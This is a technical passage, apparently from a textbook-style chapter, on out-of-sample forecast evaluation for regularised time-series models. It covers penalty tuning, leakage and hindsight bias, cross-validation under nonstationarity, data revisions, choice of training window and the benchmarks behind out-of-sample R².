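In the simplest form of step 3, the forecaster sets aside the latest part of the training window for validation. At the end of December 2015, for example, the forecaster might fit ridge with each candidate λ to the 96 months up to December 2013 and forecast the 24 months of 2014 and 2015. The forecaster then chooses the λ with the smallest squared error over those 24 months and refits the model with it on all 120 months. A month later, the forecaster repeats the procedure with every date moved forward one month.

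The penalty may need rescaling before the refit. When the ridge objective includes the factor 1/T, as it does here, the best λ in the running example is 10.4 with 96 observations and 8.3 with 120, so the forecaster should multiply the chosen value by 96/120. Without that factor, the value can stay unchanged.

Validation can be very noisy when the signal is weak. With 96 training months, the best ridge forecast in the running example should beat the zero forecast by about 0.002 in mean squared error. Over 24 validation months, that difference has a standard error of about 0.017, roughly ten times as large. Five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the window takes a turn as the validation set, uses all 120 months and lowers the standard error to about 0.008, which is still several times the expected difference. Validation can usually rule out a penalty close to zero, but it can hardly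 distinguish one strong penalty from another.

For that reason the candidate penalties should include an infinite one. Lyu and Lee (2026) include it in *Scale or speed?*, where they forecast whether stock-market volatility over the next 21 trading days will be low, medium or high. Their benchmark is a regression on volatility over the last 1, 5 and 22 days, to which they add 39 predictors describing the shape of the recent return path. They apply the ridge penalty only to the added predictors, so an infinite penalty reduces the model to the benchmark. For each year from 2005 to 2025 they refit the model on all earlier data, using the last three years of that data to choose the penalty.

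In the United States, the added predictors raised accuracy, averaged over the three classes, from 56.2% to 58.9%. In other developed markets, accuracy fell from 57.5% to 56.2%, a change that could be due to chance. In both groups, validation led to an infinite penalty in at most one of the 21 years. Success in the validation years therefore did not guarantee a gain in the test years.

### A penalty chosen with hindsight

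If we run the whole evaluation once for each λ and report the one with the lowest MSPE, our choice of λ depends on outcomes up to 2025, which no forecaster could have known in 2015.

The running example shows how much this flatters the result. Let ŷ be the OLS forecast and sŷ the ridge forecast. Over P test months, the share that minimises the MSPE in hindsight is s = Σyŷ/Σŷ², and compared with the zero forecast it lowers the MSPE by

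(Σyŷ)² / (P × Σŷ²)

If the predictors are useless and the noise variance is 1, this gain averages about 1/P. Half the time the best s is negative, which no penalty can produce, so the researcher chooses the zero forecast. The average reported gain is therefore about 1/(2P). With 120 test months, useless predictors would show an average out-of-sample R² of 0.4%. With the example's real but weak signal, choosing the penalty in hindsight gives an average R² of about 0.9%, whereas the best penalty fixed in advance would achieve 0.2%.

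Choosing λ again at each origin avoids the problem, as does choosing it once on an early period that the test excludes. Bańbura and colleagues chose it once, using data from the 1960s, and Chi and colleagues did the same with data from 1980–1999.

### When shuffled cross-validation is safe

Ordinary cross-validation shuffles the months, so the model trains partly on data from after the months it predicts. *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series* (Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo, 2018) shows that the method is still valid for purely autoregressive models, which predict a series from its own past values, provided that the models' errors are uncorrelated.

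If the model includes enough lags, each month's error is unrelated to the errors in the months around it. If it has too few, part of each month's error persists into the next. Training on the months next to a held-out month then gives the model information about that month's error, so the validation score overstates the model's accuracy. Quantargo's *k-fold Cross-Validation applied to an autoregressive model*, the documentation for software that implements the method, recommends testing the residuals for autocorrelation and discarding the cross-validated errors if the test finds any.

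The argument also holds only if the relation does not change. Schnaubelt (2019), in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series*, simulated what happens when it does. Each simulated series had 10,000 observations. A validation scheme used the first 80% to estimate how accurately a regression on five lags would forecast, and the regression's actual accuracy was measured on the last 20%. The table gives the typical (root mean squared) gap between the estimated and actual R², in percentage points, calculated from Schnaubelt's results over 1,000 simulations of each kind.

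| Validation scheme | Stable coefficients | Coefficients fall steadily by 10% | Coefficients drift at random | Coefficients move in cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation, shuffled | 1.8 | 4.4 | 16.1 | 5.3 |
| Cross-validation, in blocks of consecutive data | 1.8 | 4.1 | 15.0 | 5.1 |
| Last 10% of the data only | 3.0 | 3.4 | 9.7 | 7.0 |
| Rolling window | 1.9 | 3.1 | 12.7 | 5.5 |
| Expanding window | 1.9 | 3.1 | 12.6 | 5.5 |
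| Expanding window, tested on all later data | 2.0 | 2.9 | 10.9 | 5.8 |

Shuffled cross-validation is slightly better when the coefficients are stable, because it uses more of the data. It also does best when they move in cycles, since old conditions return. The time-ordered schemes are clearly better when the coefficients drift in one direction or at random. When the coefficients fell steadily, shuffled cross-validation overstated the R² by 3.2 points on average, and the expanding window overstated it by 1.8.

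These series are far longer than most economic ones, and the ranking depends on length. Schnaubelt explains why with an approximation for a regression of a series on its own previous value. If the coefficient is φ in the test period and φ₀ in the middle of a training window of n observations, then, leaving out a small term,

R² on new data ≈ φ² − (φ − φ₀)² − (1 − φ₀²)/n

The second term is the reduction in R² from drift, and the third is the reduction from estimation error. If φ₀ is 0.50 and φ is 0.45, drift lowers R² by 0.25 percentage points regardless of sample size. Estimation error lowers it by the same amount with 300 observations and by more than twice as much with 120. In short samples it is therefore most important to train on as much data as possible, and cross-validation does this better than schemes that begin with a small early window. When Schnaubelt varied the length of the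 series with the steady 10% fall, cross-validation was the most accurate scheme below about 2,000 observations. Nearly all monthly economic series are shorter than that, though stronger drift would presumably lower the threshold.

Results on real data favour evaluation schemes that preserve time order, with some qualifications. Schnaubelt also predicted which S&P 500 shares would beat the median share on a given day. For logistic regression, shuffled cross-validation understated the error rate by 0.50 percentage points, against 0.19 for the expanding window tested on all later data. The difference is substantial for this task, where good models are right only about 54% of the time. *A Comparative Study of Performance Estimation Methods for Time Series Forecasting*, by Cerqueira, Torgo and colleagues, compared ten schemes on 53 real series, from water consumption to share prices. The time-ordered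 schemes generally ranked higher, but the differences were not statistically significant. For decision trees, the rolling and expanding windows that moved one observation at a time ranked in the lower half.

Tuning mainly requires an error estimate with low variance, because an optimistic bias that is the same for every λ does not change which λ is chosen. A published accuracy figure must also be unbiased. It is therefore reasonable to tune by cross-validation inside each training window, as Uniejewski did with electricity prices, and take the reported errors only from the time-ordered loop outside it.

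Pellegrino (2020), in *Selecting Time-Series Hyperparameters with the Artificial Jackknife*, reduces the variance of time-ordered tuning in another way. A single pass through the data gives one error estimate, which may depend heavily on the periods it covers. Pellegrino makes many copies of the dataset, keeps each in time order, marks a different set of observations as missing in each, runs the expanding-window evaluation on every copy and averages the errors. In finite samples, this average varies less than the error from a single pass, although both converge to the same value as the sample grows. The forecasting model must be able to handle missing values, and the theory assumes that the relation between predictors and target does not change.

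### How future information gets into a test

Preparing the data before the loop starts can easily spoil the test. Suppose a researcher has 100 useless predictors and 240 months of data, keeps the 20 predictors most correlated with the target over all 240 months, and then runs a rolling evaluation with 120-month windows. A ridge forecast that halves each coefficient will have an out-of-sample R² of about 10%, ignoring chance correlations between the predictors. Every forecast used coefficients from past data only, but the selection favoured predictors that happened to work in the test months. Repeating the selection inside each window gives an R² of about −14%. The consumption-wealth variable in Welch and Goyal's study likewise lost its apparent success when they estimated its weights from past data alone.

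Standardising with full-sample averages is usually less harmful, because it does not involve the target, but it still leaks information about the future. For example, subtracting the 1980–2025 average from the 1985 interest rate gives the model evidence that rates would later be much lower. The remedy for scaling, variable selection, principal components and the filling of gaps is to do them all inside step 3.

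Forecasts over several periods create another leak. At the end of December 2015, a forecaster wants to predict the return over the next 12 months. The outcome in the training row for November 2015 is the return from December 2015 to November 2016, which shares 11 of its 12 months with the return being forecast. The last row with a complete outcome is December 2014, so the forecaster must leave out the rows from January to November 2015. The validation split within the training window needs a similar gap. Lyu and Lee, whose target covers 21 trading days, leave 21 days between the training data and each test year.

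Even one-step forecasts can contain this error if the forecaster acts before the period ends. Pollok forecasts the next day's volatility at 3:55 pm, five minutes before the US market closes, to leave time to trade on the forecast. That day's volatility is not yet complete, so the forecaster must drop the newest training row. The problem is larger for monthly statistics, because agencies publish many of them weeks after the month they describe.

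Rolling and expanding evaluation cannot guarantee that test data were excluded from a pretrained forecasting model's training. Developers train these models on large collections of time series, which may include the test period. Moving the forecast origin back to 2015 does not remove the effect of later data on the model's parameters. A clean test needs outcomes dated after the model's training data end, or series that were never public. The first option gives a short test. If the training data end in June 2026, at most five monthly outcomes are available by early December 2026.

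### Inflation forecasts from original and revised data

Revised statistics are another form of future information. The first official estimate of US economic growth in the first quarter of 2022 was −1.4%, which was revised to −1.5% a month later and −1.6% a month after that. Researchers can avoid this problem by rebuilding the dataset as it stood at each origin, using an archive such as ALFRED, where the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis keeps every published version of a series.

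In *Forecasting in the Fog*, Agyekum and Obese (2026) measured how much data revisions matter when forecasting US inflation. They forecast annual consumer price inflation 3, 6 and 12 months ahead, starting in February 2007. They refitted eight models every month on an expanding window of at least 60 months, once with the figures available at the time and once with today's figures. The target in both versions was inflation as now recorded. The nine predictors were current and past inflation, unemployment and its gap from a five-year average, employment growth, GDP growth, a second inflation measure (the PCE index) and the spread between long-term and short-term interest rates. The penalty and other settings stayed fixed throughout.

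The table gives root mean squared errors in percentage points for six of the models. The Phillips curve here is an OLS regression on current inflation and the unemployment gap. Gradient boosting adds up the predictions of many small decision trees.

| Model | 3 months, original data | 3 months, revised data | 12 months, original data | 12 months, revised data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0.81 | 0.81 | 2.14 | 2.14 |
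| Phillips curve | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| OLS, nine predictors | 0.97 | 0.90 | 2.17 | 1.78 |
| Elastic net, nine predictors | 0.91 | 0.85 | 2.00 | 1.77 |
| Random forest | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.91 | 1.80 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.87 | 0.86 | 1.30 | 1.45 |

The accuracy of the random walk and the Phillips curve hardly changes, because agencies revise consumer prices and unemployment very little. The linear models with all nine predictors lose much more accuracy. At 12 months, the out-of-sample R² relative to the random walk falls from 31% with revised data to −3% with the original data for OLS, and from 32% to 13% for the elastic net. A researcher using revised data would have rated the two equally and recommended both. The elastic net loses less accuracy than OLS at all three horizons, as expected if the penalty limits how heavily the model relies on unreliable predictors.

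Agyekum and Obese describe the differences as generally small. Apart from one result that they attribute to a numerical fault, none of their 24 comparisons between original and revised data was statistically significant. But their tests had little power to detect a difference, because the 204 forecasts made 12 months ahead overlap heavily and cover only about 17 separate years. The inflation surge of 2021–22 also dominates the errors. Gradient boosting did better with the original data, which is hard to explain except by chance.

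The original data may also be unreliable. According to Agyekum and Obese, revisions to annual PCE inflation averaged 1.4 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 3.2, and revisions to annual GDP growth had a standard deviation of 4.5. These figures look too large for genuine revisions of growth rates. They might arise if some growth rates were calculated from index values with different base years. If so, the original data for these two predictors would contain errors that forecasters at the time did not face, and the losses of the nine-predictor models would be exaggerated.

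The same doubt affects their most striking result. With revised data, PCE inflation moved the random forest's three-month forecasts by an average of 0.78 percentage points, more than any other predictor. With the original data, it moved them by only 0.04 points, and current consumer price inflation became the main predictor. Agyekum and Obese conclude that the model relied on PCE inflation largely because of hindsight in the revised data. A base-year problem in the original series would produce the same pattern.

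### Why the test is still only "pseudo" out-of-sample

Even when a test uses original data and keeps every step inside the loop, the researcher already knows what happened. Economists therefore call such tests pseudo out-of-sample. Pollok concedes that they remain open to data mining, since a researcher can run many versions and report the best. The hindsight calculation for λ also applies to the choice of predictors, target, window length and starting date.

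Some hindsight enters a test even when researchers don't search for the best specification. Bańbura and colleagues tested the Minnesota prior on forecasts from 1971 onwards, but no forecaster in 1971 could have used it because Litterman developed it in the 1980s. Published predictors were also selected for past success, often in the same years that a new study uses for its test.

Researchers can limit the problem by fixing the design before they see any results, and by disclosing when they did not. Lyu and Lee report that they planned the comparison with added predictors after seeing how well the benchmark had performed, but before scoring any of the new forecasts. Only forecasts recorded before the outcomes occur remove the problem completely, and collecting 120 of them at one a month takes ten years.

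## How long the training window should be

The running example uses 120 months of training data. A longer window would reduce estimation variance, but if the coefficients change over time, the older months would also add bias. The window length therefore trades bias against variance, as the penalty does, and the two choices interact.

### After a single break

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) showed in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* that when a relation has changed once, at a date the forecaster knows, it is often a mistake to train only on data from after the break.

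The simplest case is a forecast that averages past values of the target. Let the noise have variance 1, and suppose the true mean shifted by Δ, n months ago. The forecaster averages the latest h months, of which h − n come from before the shift. The expected squared forecast error then exceeds the noise variance by

Δ² × ((h − n)/h)² + 1/h

The first few pre-break months reduce the variance, 1/h, roughly in proportion to their number, while the squared bias starts at zero and grows with the square of their number, so it is small at first. The same reasoning showed that a small ridge penalty always helps. Comparing h = n with h = n + 1 shows that the first pre-break month helps whenever Δ² is below (n + 1)/n, so it helps for any shift of up to one standard deviation of the noise. If Δ²n is below 1/2, the error keeps falling as h grows, so the forecaster should use all the earlier data.

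For stock returns, this second condition can hold for years. If the average monthly change of the S&P 500 in Nau's data suddenly fell to zero, Δ would be 0.57/4.2, or 0.136. The average over the whole history would still be the most accurate for the first 27 months after the fall.

Pesaran and Timmermann prove more general results for regressions. The best share of pre-break data is larger when the break is small or recent, and when the noise increased at the break, because the older observations are then more precise. Their proofs assume that the predictors are unrelated to the noise at every date. The dividend-price ratio and past values of the target violate this assumption.

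Applying the results is harder, because forecasters have to estimate both the date and the size of the break. In simulations with 100 or 200 observations, Pesaran and Timmermann estimated both and used them to calculate the best window. The resulting forecasts were generally slightly worse than those from discarding everything before the estimated break. Small breaks were hard to find. In one experiment the break came after observation 25, but the average estimated date was observation 16. Dating the break worked well when it was large, but averaging forecasts over many windows without dating it worked better for small breaks. If nothing changed, or only the noise variance did, the full history generally gave the best forecasts.

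### Under steady drift

Relations can also change gradually. Song and Ding (2026), in *Decomposing Rank Reversals under Temporal Nonstationarity*, derive the error of a ridge forecast when every coefficient moves by a constant amount each month.

Take one predictor with variance d, a current coefficient β and a monthly change δ. The coefficient j months ago was β − jδ. The observations in a window of h months have an average age of (h + 1)/2, so the OLS estimate is on average β − δ(h + 1)/2. Ridge keeps a share s of that estimate, which gives an average error of

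−(1 − s)β − sδ(h + 1)/2

The first part is the usual shrinkage bias and the second comes from old data. Squaring the sum and multiplying by d turns it into a squared forecast error, to which the variance adds s²σ²/h. Summing over uncorrelated directions gives

excess squared error = R + (h + 1)J + ((h + 1)²/4)Q + V/h

where

- R = Σ d(1 − s)²β² is the regularisation bias, which does not depend on the window;
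- J = Σ ds(1 − s)βδ is the interaction between shrinkage and drift;
- Q = Σ ds²δ² is the drift energy;
- V = σ² Σ s² is the variance scale (in earlier sections, V stood for the variance after dividing by the number of months).

Setting the derivative with respect to h to zero gives the condition for the best window:

V/h² = J + (h + 1)Q/2

If shrinkage and drift do not interact, J is zero and the condition becomes

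h²(h + 1) = 2V/Q

OLS always satisfies this, because with s = 1 there is no shrinkage bias to interact with the drift. In the running example, V is 20. If Q is 0.000004, each of the 20 coefficients moves by about 0.00045 a month and takes six years to move by its own size. The best window is about 215 months. If the coefficients drift twice as fast, Q is four times as large and the best window falls to about 135 months.

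| Window for OLS, in months | Error from variance | Error from drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.333 | 0.004 | 0.337 |
| 120 | 0.167 | 0.015 | 0.181 |
| 215 | 0.093 | 0.047 | 0.140 |
| 360 | 0.056 | 0.130 | 0.186 |

At the best window, drift still adds about half as much error as estimation variance does, so shortening the window until drift adds no error makes it too short. The exact length matters little near the best window, since 150 or 300 months would add only about 0.017 to the error. In Song and Ding's simulation, making the drift eight times as fast reduced the best window from 128 observations to 32, as the formula predicts.

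Even with the best window, OLS has an excess error of 0.140, compared with 0.02 for a forecast of zero, so changing the window cannot replace the penalty here.

### Why penalty and window depend on each other

Suppose first that some coefficients in the running example are growing and others are fading, so that their contributions to J cancel. The penalty then multiplies V and Q by the same factor, s², and the best window remains 215 months, but the choice of window matters much less. With the best penalty for each window, the excess error is 0.0180 at 120 months and 0.0175 at 215, a difference of about 0.0005, compared with 0.042 for OLS. The best penalty falls from 9.1 at 120 months to 7.0 at 215.

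If all the coefficients move in the same direction relative to zero, the penalty changes the best window as well:

| Penalty, λ | All moving away from zero | Contributions cancel | All fading towards zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (OLS) | 215 months | 215 months | 215 months |
| 1 | 177 months | 215 months | 274 months |
| 8.3 | 89 months | 215 months | 1,185 months |

When coefficients are moving away from zero, old data give estimates that are too close to zero, and shrinkage pulls them closer still. A shorter window reduces this error. At this speed, the coefficients had the opposite sign six years ago. When coefficients are fading, old data overstate today's relation and shrinkage offsets this, so a longer window does less harm. Guo and Wachter's evidence suggests that published stock-return predictors belong to this second group. The figure of 1,185 months assumes that the coefficients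 have been fading at a constant rate for a century, so it is not a recommendation.

When predictors have unequal variances, the penalty also removes some of the drift. Song and Ding simulated a ridge forecast in which one coefficient drifted, and lengthened the window from 16 to 256 observations. The out-of-sample R² fell from 0.57 to −2.37 when the drifting coefficient belonged to a predictor with variance 1. It rose from 0.60 to 0.67 when the predictor's variance was 0.004, because ridge had already shrunk that coefficient almost to zero.

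The formula assumes that the coefficients drift in a straight line, that the predictors have the same variances and correlations in every candidate window, and that the noise is unrelated to the predictors. It also requires the rate of drift, which is even harder to estimate than the coefficients. In the running example, an estimate of a coefficient's monthly change from 120 months of data would have a standard error of about 0.0026, six times the change itself. A forecaster therefore has to choose the window by its forecasting accuracy on recent data, or avoid depending on a single window.

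### Choosing model and window by recent accuracy

Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2026) take the first approach in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*. They forecast the daily excess returns of 17 US industry portfolios from January 1990 to November 2016, using 129 predictors and data that begin in September 1987. The predictors include the industries' own lagged returns, monthly economic and financial series, and returns on 94 portfolios sorted by company characteristics.

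They reasoned that flexible models need more data, which means training them on older conditions. They compared ridge regression trained on the latest 64 months with a random forest trained on all past data. During each of the three recessions in the sample, ridge was more accurate in over half of the industries, although the forest can represent far more complicated relations.

ATOMS is a method for choosing both a forecasting model and its training window. In one study, it chose each month among ridge, lasso, elastic net and random forest models with various settings, fitted on windows of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 months and on all available data. A fifth of each month's trading days was kept back for validation. ATOMS compares the fitted models in pairs, averaging the difference in their squared validation errors over the latest month, the latest two months, and so on. A longer period gives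 a less noisy average but may include months when the currently worse model was better. If the long-period average differs from the shorter-period averages by more than noise would explain, ATOMS uses a shorter period.

The table gives out-of-sample R² against a forecast of zero, averaged over the 17 industries.

| How the model was chosen | 1990–2016 | Jun–Oct 1990 | May–Oct 2001 | Nov 2007–Jun 2009 |
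|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMS | 4.9% | 2.7% | 12.5% | 4.1% |
| Validation on last 32 months | 2.2% | 0.9% | 9.6% | −0.1% |
| Validation on last 128 months | 4.1% | −3.1% | 12.3% | 3.5% |
| Validation on all months | 4.3% | −3.1% | 11.7% | 3.9% |
| Cross-validation, last 36 months | 3.5% | −0.9% | 7.1% | 1.4% |
| Regime-switching model | −2.6% | −44.1% | 8.1% | −0.8% |

ATOMS's R² of 0.049 is 14% higher than the 0.043 of the best fixed validation window. The three methods with fixed validation windows chose from the same kinds of model and the same training windows as ATOMS, so the 14% measures the gain from adapting the validation period, not the gain from choosing model and training window together.

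The shortest fixed validation window performed best in 1990, the middle one in 2001 and the longest in 2007–2009. Capponi and colleagues suggest that crisis data are too noisy for short comparisons, and that a crisis may resemble an earlier crisis more than the calm months just before it.

The 1990 result, which the paper calls the starkest, is weak evidence because it covers only five months. By June 1990 only 33 months of earlier data existed, so the 32-month window and the full history differed by only one to five months. From July onwards, the shorter window left out October 1987, when the stock market crashed. Much of the gap between 0.9% and −3.1% may come from that single month.

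In a portfolio that weighted the industries by expected return and risk, the forecasts chosen by ATOMS gave an average monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.33, compared with 0.30 for the best fixed window. When the portfolio used only the sign of each forecast, the ratios were 0.359 and 0.354.

These R² figures are also suspiciously high for daily returns. Fifteen of the predictors are monthly series, ten of them portfolio returns, and the researchers assigned each monthly value to every trading day of the same month. In describing the data, they mention a lag only for the daily factors. Without a lag, a forecast for 3 June would use returns up to 30 June. Knowing a month's total return, but not how it was spread over 21 trading days, gives an R² of 1/21, or 4.8%, for daily returns. Song and Ding report about 35% for ridge on the same industries with the same kinds of predictors, which is hard to explain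 unless some predictors contain same-day information. Such a leak would affect all the methods in the table, so it casts less doubt on their ranking than on the level of predictability.

Capponi and colleagues prove that ATOMS does nearly as well as the best candidate, assuming that data from different months are independent and that the days within a month are independent draws from one distribution. They allow for a persistent hidden state of the market, provided that the data are independent once that state is known. The proof doesn't cover lagged returns, which they use as predictors, because one day's outcome then becomes one of the next day's predictors. It also doesn't cover Stambaugh bias or the tendency of volatile days to cluster within a month. Clustering means that a month of daily errors contains less information than the noise formula assumes, so ATOMS may treat chance differences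 as real changes and use too short a stretch of data. Capponi and colleagues report that the method handles dependence in practice, and leave the theory for dependent data to later work.

### Rolling, expanding, discounted and averaged windows

A forecaster can also use all the data but give recent observations more weight, instead of choosing one window length. One way is discounting, in which each observation gets γ times the weight of the next newer one, with γ slightly below 1. Another is to fit the same model on many windows of different lengths and average the forecasts. This also discounts older observations gradually, because the newest observation is in every window and the oldest is only in the longest.

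Pesaran and Pick, in *Forecast Combination Across Estimation Windows*, analyse these methods for a series whose mean has shifted. The table shows the excess squared error of each method with 100 months of data and a shift 20 months ago. The noise variance is 1, and the shift is measured in standard deviations of the noise.

| Method | No shift | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding window (100 months) | 0.010 | 0.036 | 0.112 | 0.650 |
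| Rolling window, 50 months | 0.020 | 0.034 | 0.078 | 0.380 |
| Rolling window, 20 months | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Discounting, γ = 0.99 | 0.011 | 0.031 | 0.092 | 0.519 |
| Discounting, γ = 0.95 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.046 | 0.152 |
| Average over windows of 10 to 100 months | 0.017 | 0.028 | 0.061 | 0.297 |

An expanding window is best when nothing has changed, and it loses little when the shift is small. A short rolling window is best after a large shift, provided it starts after the shift, as the 20-month window does here by construction. Discounting does well after a moderate shift, but the result depends heavily on γ. Averaging is the most accurate method for the small shift and reasonably good for the moderate one, and it requires only a choice of shortest window. For a shift of 0.4, shortening that window from 10 months to 5 would lower the error from 0.061 to 0.058, and lengthening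 it to 20 would raise the error to 0.071.

Under steady drift, discounting has no inherent advantage over a rolling window. In the drifting version of the running example, OLS with a long history and a γ of about 0.991 has an excess error of 0.140, the same as with the 215-month window. The average age of the data is about 108 months in both cases.

Pesaran and Pick also forecast weekly returns on 20 stock-index futures up to November 2008. Their baseline used only data from after the last break that a statistical test had detected. Averaging over windows within a three-year rolling sample reduced the root mean squared error by 3.2% on average. A plain expanding window reduced it by 3.0%, an 85-week rolling window by 3.2%, and discounting by 2.8% or 3.1%, depending on γ. A 15-week window reduced it by only 1.3%, so for these returns, avoiding very short samples mattered far more than the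 choice among the other methods.

The macroeconomic evidence also favours keeping old data. *Selection of an estimation window in the presence of data revisions* (Hännikäinen, 2016) finds that an expanding window often gives the most accurate forecasts of US output and inflation after a recent break. A compromise is to keep all the observations but weight each period between breaks differently. *Using all observations when forecasting under structural breaks* (Anatolyev and Kitov, 2007) finds in simulations that this weighting reduces the mean squared prediction error.

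## Benchmarks and out-of-sample R²

An MSPE is hard to judge on its own, because it depends on the units and the volatility of the target. Out-of-sample R² compares it with the squared error of a benchmark forecast made for the same dates:

out-of-sample R² = 1 − Σ (actual − forecast)² / Σ (actual − benchmark forecast)²

An out-of-sample R² of 5% means that the model's squared errors add up to 5% less than the benchmark's. At zero the two are equally accurate, and R² can fall below zero without limit. Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample $R^2$*, define it as a comparison of two forecasting models and use the average of the training outcomes as the benchmark. Other researchers use other benchmarks, and the same model can look excellent or useless depending on which is used.

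### One set of forecasts, four scores

Suppose inflation has averaged 2.5% over a long training window and stood at 3.0% just before the test. Each month, a model forecasts that inflation will move a tenth of the way back to 2.5%.

| Month | Actual | Model's forecast | Last value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 2.95 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 3.13 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 3.40 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 3.31 | 3.4 |
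| 5 | 4.0 | 3.67 | 3.8 |
| 6 | 4.3 | 3.85 | 4.0 |

The model's squared errors add up to 0.75. Four benchmarks give four different scores:

| Benchmark forecast | Benchmark's sum of squared errors | Model's out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 82.98 | 99.1% |
| Historical mean (2.5%) | 9.48 | 92.1% |
| Mean of the six test months (3.7%) | 0.84 | 10.6% |
| Random walk (last value) | 0.43 | −74.6% |

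A forecast of zero is hard to beat for monthly stock returns but makes little sense for inflation. The historical mean is a weak benchmark here because inflation had already moved away from it. Only the comparison with the random walk shows that a forecaster would have done better without the model.

A forecaster could not have used the mean of the test months, because it depends on all six outcomes. Even so, the denominator of R² is often calculated from this mean. The standard R² function in scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, uses the mean of the outcomes it is given, which in a test are the test outcomes. Of all constant forecasts, this mean has the smallest sum of squared errors, so even a forecaster who predicted the true long-run mean every period would score below zero. With P independent test outcomes, that forecaster's R² would be about −1/(P − 1), which is −0.8%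 for 120 months but −33% for four quarters.

In *Global Persistence, Local Residual Structure*, Roshka (2026) forecasts 93 series, mostly investment measures for US companies, over test years of four quarters. Roshka's preferred model raises R² by 4.7 percentage points when the denominator uses the test-year mean, and by 6.7 points when it uses the training mean. The size of the improvement therefore depends on the convention, but the two calculations must also differ in something besides the mean. The test-year mean gives the smaller denominator, so the same reduction in squared error should raise R² more with that mean than with the training mean.

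An estimated benchmark is slightly easier to beat. Hawinkel and colleagues show that the average of n training outcomes has an expected squared error of (n + 1)/n times the variance of the target. In the running example, this error is 1.0285 for the 120-month mean, compared with 1.02 for a forecast of zero. The zero forecast therefore has an R² of 0.8% against the historical mean without using any predictors, which is four times the best ridge forecast's gain over zero. To credit a gain to the predictors, the researcher should estimate the model's intercept and the benchmark's mean from the same window.

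Out-of-sample R² also depends on how the test periods are combined. Hawinkel and colleagues distinguish pooling, which adds up all the squared errors before dividing, from averaging the R² of separate test periods. In the inflation example, the pooled R² against the random walk is −75%, but the average of the six monthly figures is −59%, because the month with an exact forecast counts as 100%.

### Theil's U and the mean absolute scaled error

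Many exchange-rate studies report Theil's U, named after the econometrician Henri Theil. In its most useful form it is the model's root mean squared error divided by that of the random walk, so it contains the same information as R² against the random walk:

R² = 1 − U²

The inflation model has a U of 1.32, and values above 1 mean that the random walk was more accurate. Some researchers also use U for the root mean squared error divided by the typical size of the target. By that definition, the inflation model has a U of 0.10, but almost any forecast of a series that stays far from zero will look accurate.

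The mean absolute scaled error, which Rob Hyndman and Anne Koehler proposed in 2006, divides the model's average absolute error in the test by the average absolute one-step change in the training data. It gives less weight to extreme errors than R² does and allows comparisons across series with different units. But a model can score below 1 and still be less accurate than the random walk in the test. The inflation model's average absolute error is 0.315, against 0.25 for the random walk. If inflation had moved by an average of 0.35 points a month during training, the model's scaled error would be 0.90 and the random walk's 0.71.

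### Why a regularised model needs two benchmarks

Comparing a regularised model with OLS, using the same predictors, windows and test dates, shows whether the penalty reduced forecast error. Because OLS may itself forecast very poorly, judging whether the forecasts are useful requires a comparison with the best simple forecast for the series. This is usually the random walk for a persistent level, and the historical mean or zero for a return.

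| Compared with OLS | Compared with the simple forecast | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Better | The penalty reduced estimation error, and the predictors carry usable information |
| Better | Worse | The penalty reduced estimation error, but the simple forecast is still preferable |
| Worse | Better | The predictors carry usable information, but this penalty was too strong or of the wrong kind |
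| Worse | Worse | Nothing in favour of the regularised model |

Regularised models often beat OLS but lose to a simple forecast. In Bańbura and colleagues' 12-month forecasts of the federal funds rate, the seven-variable model with the Minnesota prior has an R² of 96% against OLS and −71% against the random walk with drift. Reporting only the first figure would badly mislead readers.

A model can lose to the simple forecast even when its predictors are useful. In the running example, ridge regression that halves each coefficient has an R² of −2.6% against a forecast of zero, although the predictors do explain 2% of the variation.

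A model can also beat the simple forecast but lose to OLS. With 1,200 months of data in the running example, OLS has an R² of 0.3% relative to a forecast of zero, while ridge that shrinks each coefficient to 5% of its OLS value has an R² of 0.2%. In this case, it is better to keep the predictors and reduce the penalty.

If ridge keeps the same share of every coefficient, it cannot do worse than both OLS and zero. Its forecasts lie between theirs, and the squared error of a forecast between two others is never above the larger of their two errors. A model that loses to both comparisons is therefore often shrinking towards something other than the simple forecast. The inflation model illustrates this. Had OLS estimated that inflation moves only 3% of the way back to its mean each month, its R² against the random walk would have been −19%. Stronger shrinkage towards the mean lowers it to −75%.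 (Methods that shrink some coefficients more than others, such as the lasso, can also lose to both by removing the useful ones.)

A model can win both comparisons even if most of its predictors don't improve its forecasts. If inflation is persistent, a regression that includes last month's inflation will usually beat the historical mean. To show that interest rates or employment improve the forecasts, the researcher needs a model that also beats one using past inflation alone.

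### The direction and size of a forecast

Song and Ding derive an identity that separates the reasons for a good or bad score. They fit a model several times with different random seeds or training splits, average the resulting forecasts, and measure R² against a forecast of zero. The average R² of the separate fits is exactly

R² = 2ag − g² − u

- Alignment, a, is the sum of the products of outcomes and average forecasts, divided by the square root of the product of their sums of squares. It is a correlation calculated without subtracting means.
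- Forecast size, g, is the root mean square of the average forecast divided by that of the outcomes. Song and Ding call it aggressiveness.
- Instability, u, is the average squared deviation of the separate forecasts from their average, divided by the mean square of the outcomes.

The identity follows from expanding the squared error. Forecasting with the average of the fits removes u. For a ridge regression on a given window, u is already zero because refitting produces the same fit.

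With u at zero, R² is positive only if a is positive and g is below 2a, so a forecast with weak alignment has to be small. Multiplying every forecast by a/g gives the highest possible score, a². Inserting expected values from the running example gives:

| Forecast | Alignment, a | Size, g | R² against zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | 0.046 | 0.43 | −14.4% |
| Ridge keeping half | 0.046 | 0.21 | −2.6% |
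| Best ridge | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.2% |
| True coefficients | 0.14 | 0.14 | 2.0% |

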